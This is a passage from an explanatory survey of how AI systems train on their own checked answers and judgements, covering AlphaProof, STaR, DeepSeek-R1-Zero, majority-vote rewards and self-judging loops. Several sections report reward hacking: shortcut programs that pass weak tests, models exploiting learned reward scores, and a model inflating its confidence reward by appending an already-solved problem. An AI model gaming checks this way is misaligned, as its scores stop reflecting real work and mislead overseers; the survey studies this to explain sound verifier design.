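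Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof started with a great deal of human knowledge. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Self-training then required a large supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting position like Go's empty board. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced many versions of each problem, about 80 million statements in all.

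For each attempt, the system chose a statement and randomly decided whether to try to prove or disprove it. It favoured statements that were new or that it solved only some of the time, and it gave harder ones more search. The network then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs but not on the failed attempts. Human-written proofs made up a tenth of each batch.

This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips running for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that rate even with vastly more search. As with pass@k, this suggests that training did more than make existing solutions easier to find, at least within the amounts of search the researchers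 tried.

AlphaProof can also continue training on a single hard problem. A language model and a program write hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. If the problem is to prove something for every whole number, one variant might cover only even numbers. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem, and Lean checks every attempt. The table shows how the share of problems solved rose with computation. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.

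| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 76 percent of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73 percent in algebra, but only 20 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

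Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Two independent mathematicians gave every solution full marks. The total score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point below gold.

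This fell short of the best students, and AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six. It also had help on problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof. Another language model suggested 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof had to find the right one. It quickly disproved at least 98 percent of the wrong suggestions on two of the problems, but only 7 percent on the hardest. The result is good evidence that a system can go well beyond the human proofs it started from, but not of superhuman mathematics.

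### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check that the formal statement matches the intended one. For example, (n − 1) + 1 = n is true for every integer. But if a translator declares n as a natural number in Lean, subtraction can't go below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0 and the equation fails when n is 0. Lean would then accept a disproof of the translated statement even though the original is true.

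A mistranslation can also make a hard problem trivial. Suppose a problem concerns numbers that are less than 2 or greater than 3, and the translator writes "and" instead of "or". No number satisfies both conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. Hubert and colleagues found contradictory assumptions and false statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of formal test problems, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof.

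Mistakes in translating problems into formal statements do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise. If it's false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. But the mistakes matter when someone claims to have solved the original problem. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, human experts judged the translation model's first attempt correct 60 percent of the time overall, and only 33 percent of the time in combinatorics.

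For some training problems, AlphaProof could check a translation by proving it equivalent to a correct Lean version, but a person had to supply that version. Proving equivalence also would not reveal any mistake that both versions shared.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. All their attempts to translate one combinatorics problem failed on the first day. In a side experiment, the translation model correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, but people who understood the originals had to confirm this.

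## Language models trained on their own checked answers

A language model can reason in ordinary language, without formal statements, if a program checks only its final answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the answer with one a person supplied. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Developers then train the model on the attempts that pass, and the updated model makes new attempts. The loop works like expert iteration, with repeated attempts in place of a search through moves. This check takes less work than checking a formal proof, but it is weaker because it doesn't cover how the model reached the answer.

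### STaR

An early version for language models came from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. One of their datasets was CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 multiple-choice training questions about everyday life. The questions come with right answers but no explanations, and the method needs only ten worked explanations to start. It has five steps:

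1. Put the ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write an explanation and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the explanations that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write an explanation that leads to it.
4. Remove the hints, and fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
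5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. Without it, a question that the model keeps getting wrong never enters the training data, so the model stops improving once it has learned from the questions it can already solve. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a fruit market and a grocery cart. When the grocery cart is marked as correct, the model only has to explain why that answer fits.

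The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the model nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 73.0 percent and is about 30 times larger. People score 89 percent.

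Hints made the most difference in arithmetic. After one round with hints, GPT-J's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from less than 1 percent to 32 percent. Without hints, it generally had to master adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next length.

The loop can't start if the base model almost never succeeds. GPT-2 failed to improve even at arithmetic. When questions have few options, the model also often picks the right one by luck. Suppose it reasons correctly on 40 percent of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, it guesses right on another 12 percent of all questions, so 12 of every 52 explanations that pass the filter, or 23 percent, are bad. With two options, that share rises to 43 percent. Zelikman and colleagues had no way to filter out this bad reasoning.

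Training only on successes may also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as a baseline and describes it as often damaging calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its chance of being right.

### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a simpler version, called ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and fine-tuned the base model on them. They left out the hints because, in early tests, hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

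Zelikman and colleagues had preferred hints to random sampling for much the same reason. When they sampled more varied solutions from GPT-J, more of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, and the trained model got worse. PaLM 2 was stronger, so its correct answers probably came from sound reasoning more often.

Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 problems that a language model had solved at least once. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human-written solution to each problem and another copy on a model-written solution to each. The copy trained on model-written solutions scored higher. The researchers suspect that the model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write itself. They still used human answers to decide which of the model's solutions to keep.

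Repeating the loop helped a little in mathematics. The largest model scored about 41 percent on new problems after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three, compared with 40.3 percent after a single round with three times as many solutions. In programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, a second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting, or learning details of the training problems that don't carry over to new ones.

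### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions. A program gave each response one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. DeepSeek didn't use a second neural network to score the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such scores during long training.

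For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm then compared each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. An older method, PPO, trains another large model to predict the reward, and the group average makes that model unnecessary. The table gives the advantages when the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

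| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, and the model also learns from failures, which STaR and ReST-EM discard. But if all 16 responses fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

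R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million responses in 10,400 steps. Its average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Both figures are well above the average human contestant's score, though the best contestants score much higher than that average.

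The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, often after writing "wait". DeepSeek hadn't trained it on examples of this behaviour, but the base model's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which lets reinforcement learning select and strengthen the good ones.

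R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public version, R1, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and another model rewrite them more clearly. An early version trained on this small set followed instructions better but scored only 59.0 percent on the AIME. Further training, including more reinforcement learning, raised the score to 79.8 percent in the final R1.

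### One problem, or none

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested how few problems this kind of training needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by filling every batch with copies of a single problem. Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

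One of the most effective problems asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7. The base model could already do most of the problem, and gave 12.7 in 58 percent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6 percent. The dataset's answer was 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

The model solved this problem nearly every time within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Late in training, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into gibberish in several languages, while its solutions to test problems remained readable. It can't have learned much mathematics from one problem it could already nearly solve, so most of the gain must have come from elicitation.

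Much of the gain came from fixing the format of the model's answers. Before training, the model sometimes gave no final answer. On one test problem, it just repeated the word "Highlight". Wang and colleagues found that format fixes also explained a large part of the gain from the 1,209 problems, but that the sail problem brought some improvement beyond formatting.

The result depends heavily on the base model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model of the same size, went from 3.2 to 43.6 percent with one problem but reached 57.2 percent with 1,209. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only five points from the sail problem and even less from the full set. Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the best test scores, which makes the results look slightly better than a developer could expect.

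Choosing the problem can also take more data than training on it. Wang and colleagues ranked the 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during an earlier training run on all of them. But training on nearly any single problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points, so the ranking wasn't essential. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology.

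*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no human-written problems. A language model invents short programs and inputs for them, and a computer runs each program to find its output. The computer rejects programs that are unsafe, fail to run, or give different outputs when rerun. Each valid program can become one of three kinds of task. Suppose a program adds up the digits of a number and multiplies the sum by three, so that 47 gives 33.

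- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input 47.
- Abduction: find an input that gives 33. Both 47 and 29 are right, and the computer can check any proposal by running the program on it.
- Induction: write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

The same model attempts the tasks and learns from the results. A task is useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, for the same reason that R1-Zero learns nothing from a group of 16 equally good responses.

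The table shows what people still supplied in each experiment:

| Experiment | Human-written problems | Source of the verdict | Worked solutions from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR on CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | An answer to each | 10, in the prompt |
| ReST-EM on mathematics | 7,500 | An answer to each | A few, in the prompt |
| R1-Zero | About 80,000 | Answers and program tests | None |
| One-problem training | 1 | One answer | None |
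| Absolute Zero | None | Running the code | None |

All five started from base models trained on huge amounts of human writing. People also chose what kinds of task the models practised and what counted as success. Absolute Zero needs no human answers because its tasks are all about code, so a computer can check each answer by running the code, which it can't do for a history question.

### Slightly longer sums

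*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports arithmetic experiments in which models learned to solve sums far longer than any they were given correct answers for. The models first trained on correct examples of limited length. They then solved slightly longer problems, a filter removed suspicious answers, and the models trained on the rest before moving to still longer problems. The same method worked for mazes and for tasks such as copying or reversing text.

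The problems must get harder in small steps. A model that has learned to add ten-digit numbers may still be right on most 11-digit sums but fail on nearly all 20-digit ones. If it answers 11-digit sums and trains on those answers, it can then solve many 12-digit sums. STaR showed a milder version of this effect. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to GPT-J's training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had never trained on sums of those lengths.

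Errors can accumulate from round to round. Suppose each round spoils 2 percent of the labels that would otherwise have been right, and later rounds correct none of them. After 20 rounds, 67 percent of labels are right. If a filter cuts the new errors to 0.1 percent per round, 98 percent are still right. *Self-Improving Transformers* reports that label errors can build up in this way, but that even a weak check can prevent it.

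The filters use answer length and majority voting, and neither requires knowing the correct answer. The sum of two 12-digit numbers has 12 or 13 digits, for example, so an 11-digit answer must be wrong. Majority voting catches many of the other errors, but both methods miss an error that has the right length and appears in most attempts. A filter can discard many correct answers here without leaving too little training data, because a program can generate any number of new sums.

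In STaR and R1-Zero, the filter uses a known answer, so it adds outside information about each problem. In these arithmetic experiments, the filter mostly keeps the model's occasional errors out of the next round's training data. The model gains new ability by taking a procedure it has largely learned and applying it to longer and longer inputs. This works well for addition because each extra digit requires the same steps, whereas a harder mathematics problem often requires an idea that easier ones don't.

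### The dispute over new ability

Researchers agree that training on checked answers makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but not on whether the model can then solve problems that its base model couldn't. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A 2 percent chance per attempt gives an 87 percent chance over 100 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared trained models with their base models across several model families and training algorithms. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Suppose a base model solves every problem 2 percent of the time, and training raises this to 60 percent on seven problems out of ten but lowers it to zero on the other three. Given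 enough attempts, the base model will probably solve those three problems, which the trained model no longer can.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems in total. In the example, the base model overtakes it at about 60 attempts.

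Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, added new patterns of reasoning.

High scores at large k can overstate what the base model can do. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answers, at least on the hardest problems.

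ReST-EM didn't show the same reversal. Singh and colleagues found that their trained model beat its base model at every k they tried, with the largest gap usually at one attempt. They restarted training from the base model in each round and limited how many solutions each problem contributed, which may have kept the model's attempts more varied. Or they may not have tried a k large enough for the reversal to appear.

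One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs are too short to create new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 project from Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can take a model beyond its base model with the help of a curriculum, which sets the order of the practice problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* makes a more modest claim in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

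A few decisions can still make a large difference. As in the earlier example of a 20-step problem, a model that gets better at steps it could already take may start to solve problems it almost never solved before, even if it improves at only one rare but crucial step.

The curriculum result is consistent with the controlled experiments in which pass@128 rose only when practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

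### Random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on their answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

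There are three competing explanations. The first involves clipping, which limits how far training can change a token's probability in one batch. With a limit of 20 percent in each direction, a token that starts at 90 percent can fall to 72 percent before clipping stops it, but it can never reach its upper limit of 108 percent. Clipping therefore stops only the decreases, so random rewards raise the token's probability on balance. A token at 2 percent can reach both limits, so clipping can stop its increases too. Random rewards can thus strengthen a model's existing tendencies, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it in mathematics.

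Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. This doesn't explain why the model didn't use the stored answers before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that even meaningless rewards can switch Qwen from general reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

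The third explanation is that strong models from any family can benefit from this training. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to be a meaningful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. It also notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt wording, so a study that omits the usual instruction to put the answer in a box may start from an artificially low score. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

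*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the input matters even when the reward is random. In its experiments, training a version of OLMo-2 on random tokens alone gave sharply different results from training it on random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

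For comparison, Wang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail problem and kept the rest of the training the same. Their training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs. In one run they used only this bonus.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
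| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725 | 64.4% |

Training without any reward produced about 70 percent of the gain that the usual reward produced. Another run rewarded only the answer 929725, which the model practically never gives, so it was in effect a second run without rewards, and it ended with almost the same score. When training instead rewarded the answer 4, which the base model sometimes gives, the model learned to give that answer, and its final score was lower than with no reward.

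These results make it risky to assume that a correct reward caused an improvement. A convincing experiment would include a run with random rewards, models from more than one family and test problems newer than the models. The reward does appear to matter for improvement beyond these easy gains. In the sail experiment, a nearly correct answer was worth about 11 points more than no reward, and in the studies of Qwen, only correct rewards reliably helped on problems it hadn't seen.

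### When passing the check differs from solving the task

A check that makes random mistakes can still be useful. If it accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, regardless of their content, right answers still receive more reward on average, so the errors slow training without reversing it. But if the wrong answers that pass have something in common, the model can learn to produce that feature every time. *Checking the Checkers* identifies the structure of the errors as one of the main factors in how training responds to a faulty check.

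For example, someone might ask for a program that returns the largest number in a list and test it on (3, 9, 2) and (5, 8, 1). A program that always returns the second number passes both tests. If one response out of 16 uses this shortcut and the rest fail, that response gets an advantage of 3.87. Training reinforces the shortcut more strongly than it would reinforce a correct solution to an easier problem.

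For about 7,700 programming problems without public tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write some. DeepSeek discarded tests that correct human-written programs failed and, to avoid weak tests, chose from the rest those that exposed known wrong programs. This last step depends on having wrong programs that contain the same kinds of mistakes the model will make.

Multiple-choice answers are easier to check, but bad reasoning is more likely to be rewarded. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, and the reward depended only on the chosen option. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model with faulty reasoning can still pick the right option, by guessing or by tending to prefer certain options, and that the reward then reinforces the faulty reasoning. More options make lucky guesses rarer. Removing the options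 would also help, but would discard wrong answers that people wrote to catch common mistakes. The paper therefore recommends designing better wrong options, so that faulty reasoning leads to one of them.

A model can exploit a flaw in the check only if it sometimes finds the flaw by chance. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. A check that worked well for a weak model may therefore fail for a stronger one, because it tries more things that might pass.

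For tasks such as writing, no simple program can check the result, so DeepSeek trained other models to score R1's responses. It used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that longer training on such scores could lead the model to exploit them.

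## Language models trained on their own judgements

Many tasks have neither a list of right answers nor a program that can test the output. A developer can still run the same kind of loop using the model's own judgements. The training algorithm might reward the model's most common answer, the response it rates highest, or the one it is most confident about. Internal coherence maximization instead looks for answers that predict one another. The data-processing inequality implies that a fully closed loop can only make what the model already knows easier to use. The practical gain depends on how often the model's judgements are right and on what repeated training does to the wrong ones.

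### Majority vote

In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at Google had a language model answer each training question many times. They took the most common answer as the pseudo-label and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to it. The method is the same as STaR, except that a vote replaces the known answer.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 responses to a question. Each response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm updates the model on 32 of the responses. Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

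| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains are largest for Qwen models in mathematics, where random rewards had also produced large gains. Almost any reward would therefore probably have elicited some of the improvement. That explanation fits the Llama results less well, since random rewards did little for Llama models.

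After training, the model's single attempts were more accurate than its majority vote had been at the start. This is possible because the pseudo-labels change during training. If practice on easier questions improves the model's algebra, it may begin to give the right answer to a harder question more often than a common wrong one, and the next vote produces a better label. In a run on questions from the AMC, another American mathematics contest, the accuracy of single attempts and of the vote rose together. Zuo and colleagues also compared TTRL with the same training on ground-truth answers to the test questions, and found that TTRL performed nearly as well.

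They argue that the rewards can be more accurate than the labels used to compute them. Suppose the 64 responses contain the right answer four times, one wrong answer eight times, and 52 other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the wrong answer that appears eight times, but the 52 responses with other wrong answers still correctly receive no reward. This accuracy is less reassuring because the only responses rewarded are the eight with the most common wrong answer.

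### The model as judge

Voting among a model's answers works only when the answers are short and a program can count them, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) instead uses a short list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

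The principles serve as the seed data. People write a few sentences, and the model produces a very large number of labels by deciding how each sentence applies to each case. Anthropic still used human preference labels to train for helpfulness, so the model was not trained only on its own judgements.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper from researchers at Meta and New York University, used one model both to write responses and to judge them. The model started from a small set of human-written instructions and ratings. In each round it wrote new prompts and several responses to each, then scored the responses out of five using a written guide. The researchers trained it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The updated model did the judging in the next round, so the judging could improve too. Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4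 Turbo rose from about 10 to about 20 percent. However, another language model judged these comparisons, and the responses became more than twice as long. Language models tend to favour long responses when judging, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement.

The training method for such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

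loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for w over l grows relative to the frozen copy's. If the judge ranks a pair in the wrong order, training makes the worse response more likely.

### Confidence

Intuitor, from 2025, needs neither a vote nor a written judgement. Its reward is "self-certainty", an average over all the tokens of a response:

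self-certainty = average of KL(uniform distribution ‖ model's next-token distribution)

Intuitor's confidence score is zero when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability, and it rises as the model becomes more confident. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would score 0.74 bits, and 99 and 1 percent would score 2.33 bits. Intuitor's reported results in mathematics are similar to those of reinforcement learning with known answers.

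Confidence is a useful reward only while it tracks correctness, and training can break that link. In one run, the developers measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. The model in training learned to add a problem it had already solved to the end of its response, which raised the average certainty without improving the answer. The developers didn't see this behaviour when they measured certainty with the current model instead.

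### Problems the model sets itself

*R-Zero* (2025) also removes the human-written questions. It starts with two copies of one base model: a Challenger, which writes problems, and a Solver, which trains on its own most common answer to each problem. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers to a problem agree, because such problems are neither too easy nor too hard.

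According to VentureBeat, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent by the third. These figures are estimates, because a stronger language model, about as capable as GPT-4, judged which labels were correct. The Challenger's reward probably contributes to the decline, since it is highest for problems on which the vote is least reliable. When 95 percent of the Solver's answers agree, the vote is usually right, but the Challenger receives little reward.

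A little outside information can help. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) uses a small labelled set alongside the pseudo-labels and reports that pseudo-label quality rose over three rounds even as the selected problems became harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's two roles but shows the Challenger a few human-written problems and adds others to the Solver's training data.

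### Measuring the value of a model's judgement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from its own judgement before any training takes place. They defined the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the responses and J(f) is their average score against the ground truth. The judge g gives each response a mark û_g, and w turns the mark into a weight, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The term f[w(û_g)] stands for f's responses after reweighting. In self-training, f and g are the same model.

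Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. It then accepts 56 percent of its answers, and 57 percent of those are right. The gap is the difference between this accuracy and the original 40 percent, or 17 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. The relative gap is 17 points divided by the 60 points of possible improvement, or about 29 percent.

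Song and colleagues had base models from several families write 128 responses to each question and judge each response once. On mathematics problems, larger models had a positive gap, but the smallest usually did not, even though they answered some questions correctly. When the judge had to give reasons and a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute.

Selecting among their own answers improved models' accuracy on trivia questions by less than one percentage point, even for a model with 72 billion parameters that answered 41 percent of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and the solutions it selected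 were 17 points more accurate. The 7B version gained nothing, so a particular model may be unable to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle.

When separate models wrote and judged the responses, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Using a weak judge to select from a strong model's responses therefore may not improve the output. Combining judgements can help. For Qwen-2 1.5B on school-level word problems, two methods of judging had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points, while accepting only the responses that passed both gave a gap of 7.7 points.

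Song and colleagues also repeated the loop on word problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't last noticeably longer in the larger models. The example above shows why this might happen. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the newly trained model will mostly write answers that the judge accepts. The judge can't detect the remaining 43 percent of wrong answers, so selecting again brings no improvement.

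The trained 7B model's pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge rejects some rare correct answers, so training removes them along with the errors. The two smaller models' accuracy rose by more than the gap after the first round. The extra gain came from learning the required answer format, so a rise in accuracy can overstate how well a model judges answers.

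### Recognising facts before recalling them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that a model can recognise some facts that it can't yet recall. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight models on several paraphrases of each. They then asked each model either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was right. All the models learned to recognise the answers before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

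This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trivia result. Song and colleagues' measure depends on the model choosing from answers it wrote. If the model can recognise a fact but almost never writes it, there is usually no right answer to choose. Facts it can reliably recall leave little room for improvement.

The judgements can also be out of date. Davidson and colleagues replaced some of the invented facts with new versions, as when a town elects a new mayor. The models switched to giving the new answers, but as judges they accepted the old ones as well. Their training text included the new facts but, like most news, contained no statement that the old ones were wrong. A training loop that relied on these judgements could reward both old and new answers.

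### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how nearly a closed loop matches training with ground-truth labels. It used logic puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. She is therefore a knave, and since her statement is false, Bob must be a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible solutions, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

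The loop has only a language model and a set of unlabelled puzzles. In its basic form, each round works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model judges each solution 16 times.
3. A solution counts as right if at least 60 percent of the verdicts accept it, and as wrong if at least 60 percent reject it. The program discards the rest.
4. DPO trains the model on pairs of one "right" and one "wrong" solution.

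In the oracle version, a program compares the solutions with the true answers instead. Most runs trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters:

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
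| One round, own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| One round, true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Two rounds with own verdicts, then one with true answers | 85.0% | 61.9% | 25.0% | 52.6% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5, own verdicts | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5, true answers | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

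Qi and colleagues report that the closed loop remains 8 to 13 points behind oracle supervision. The 13-point figure compares 40.7 with 53.3 percent, but the oracle run had an extra round and harder practice puzzles. With one round each on the same puzzles, the gap is about six points, and the closed loop achieves 62 percent of the oracle's gain. It achieves about 60 percent in the other two pairs of runs, one with three rounds and the other with harder puzzles in the second round.

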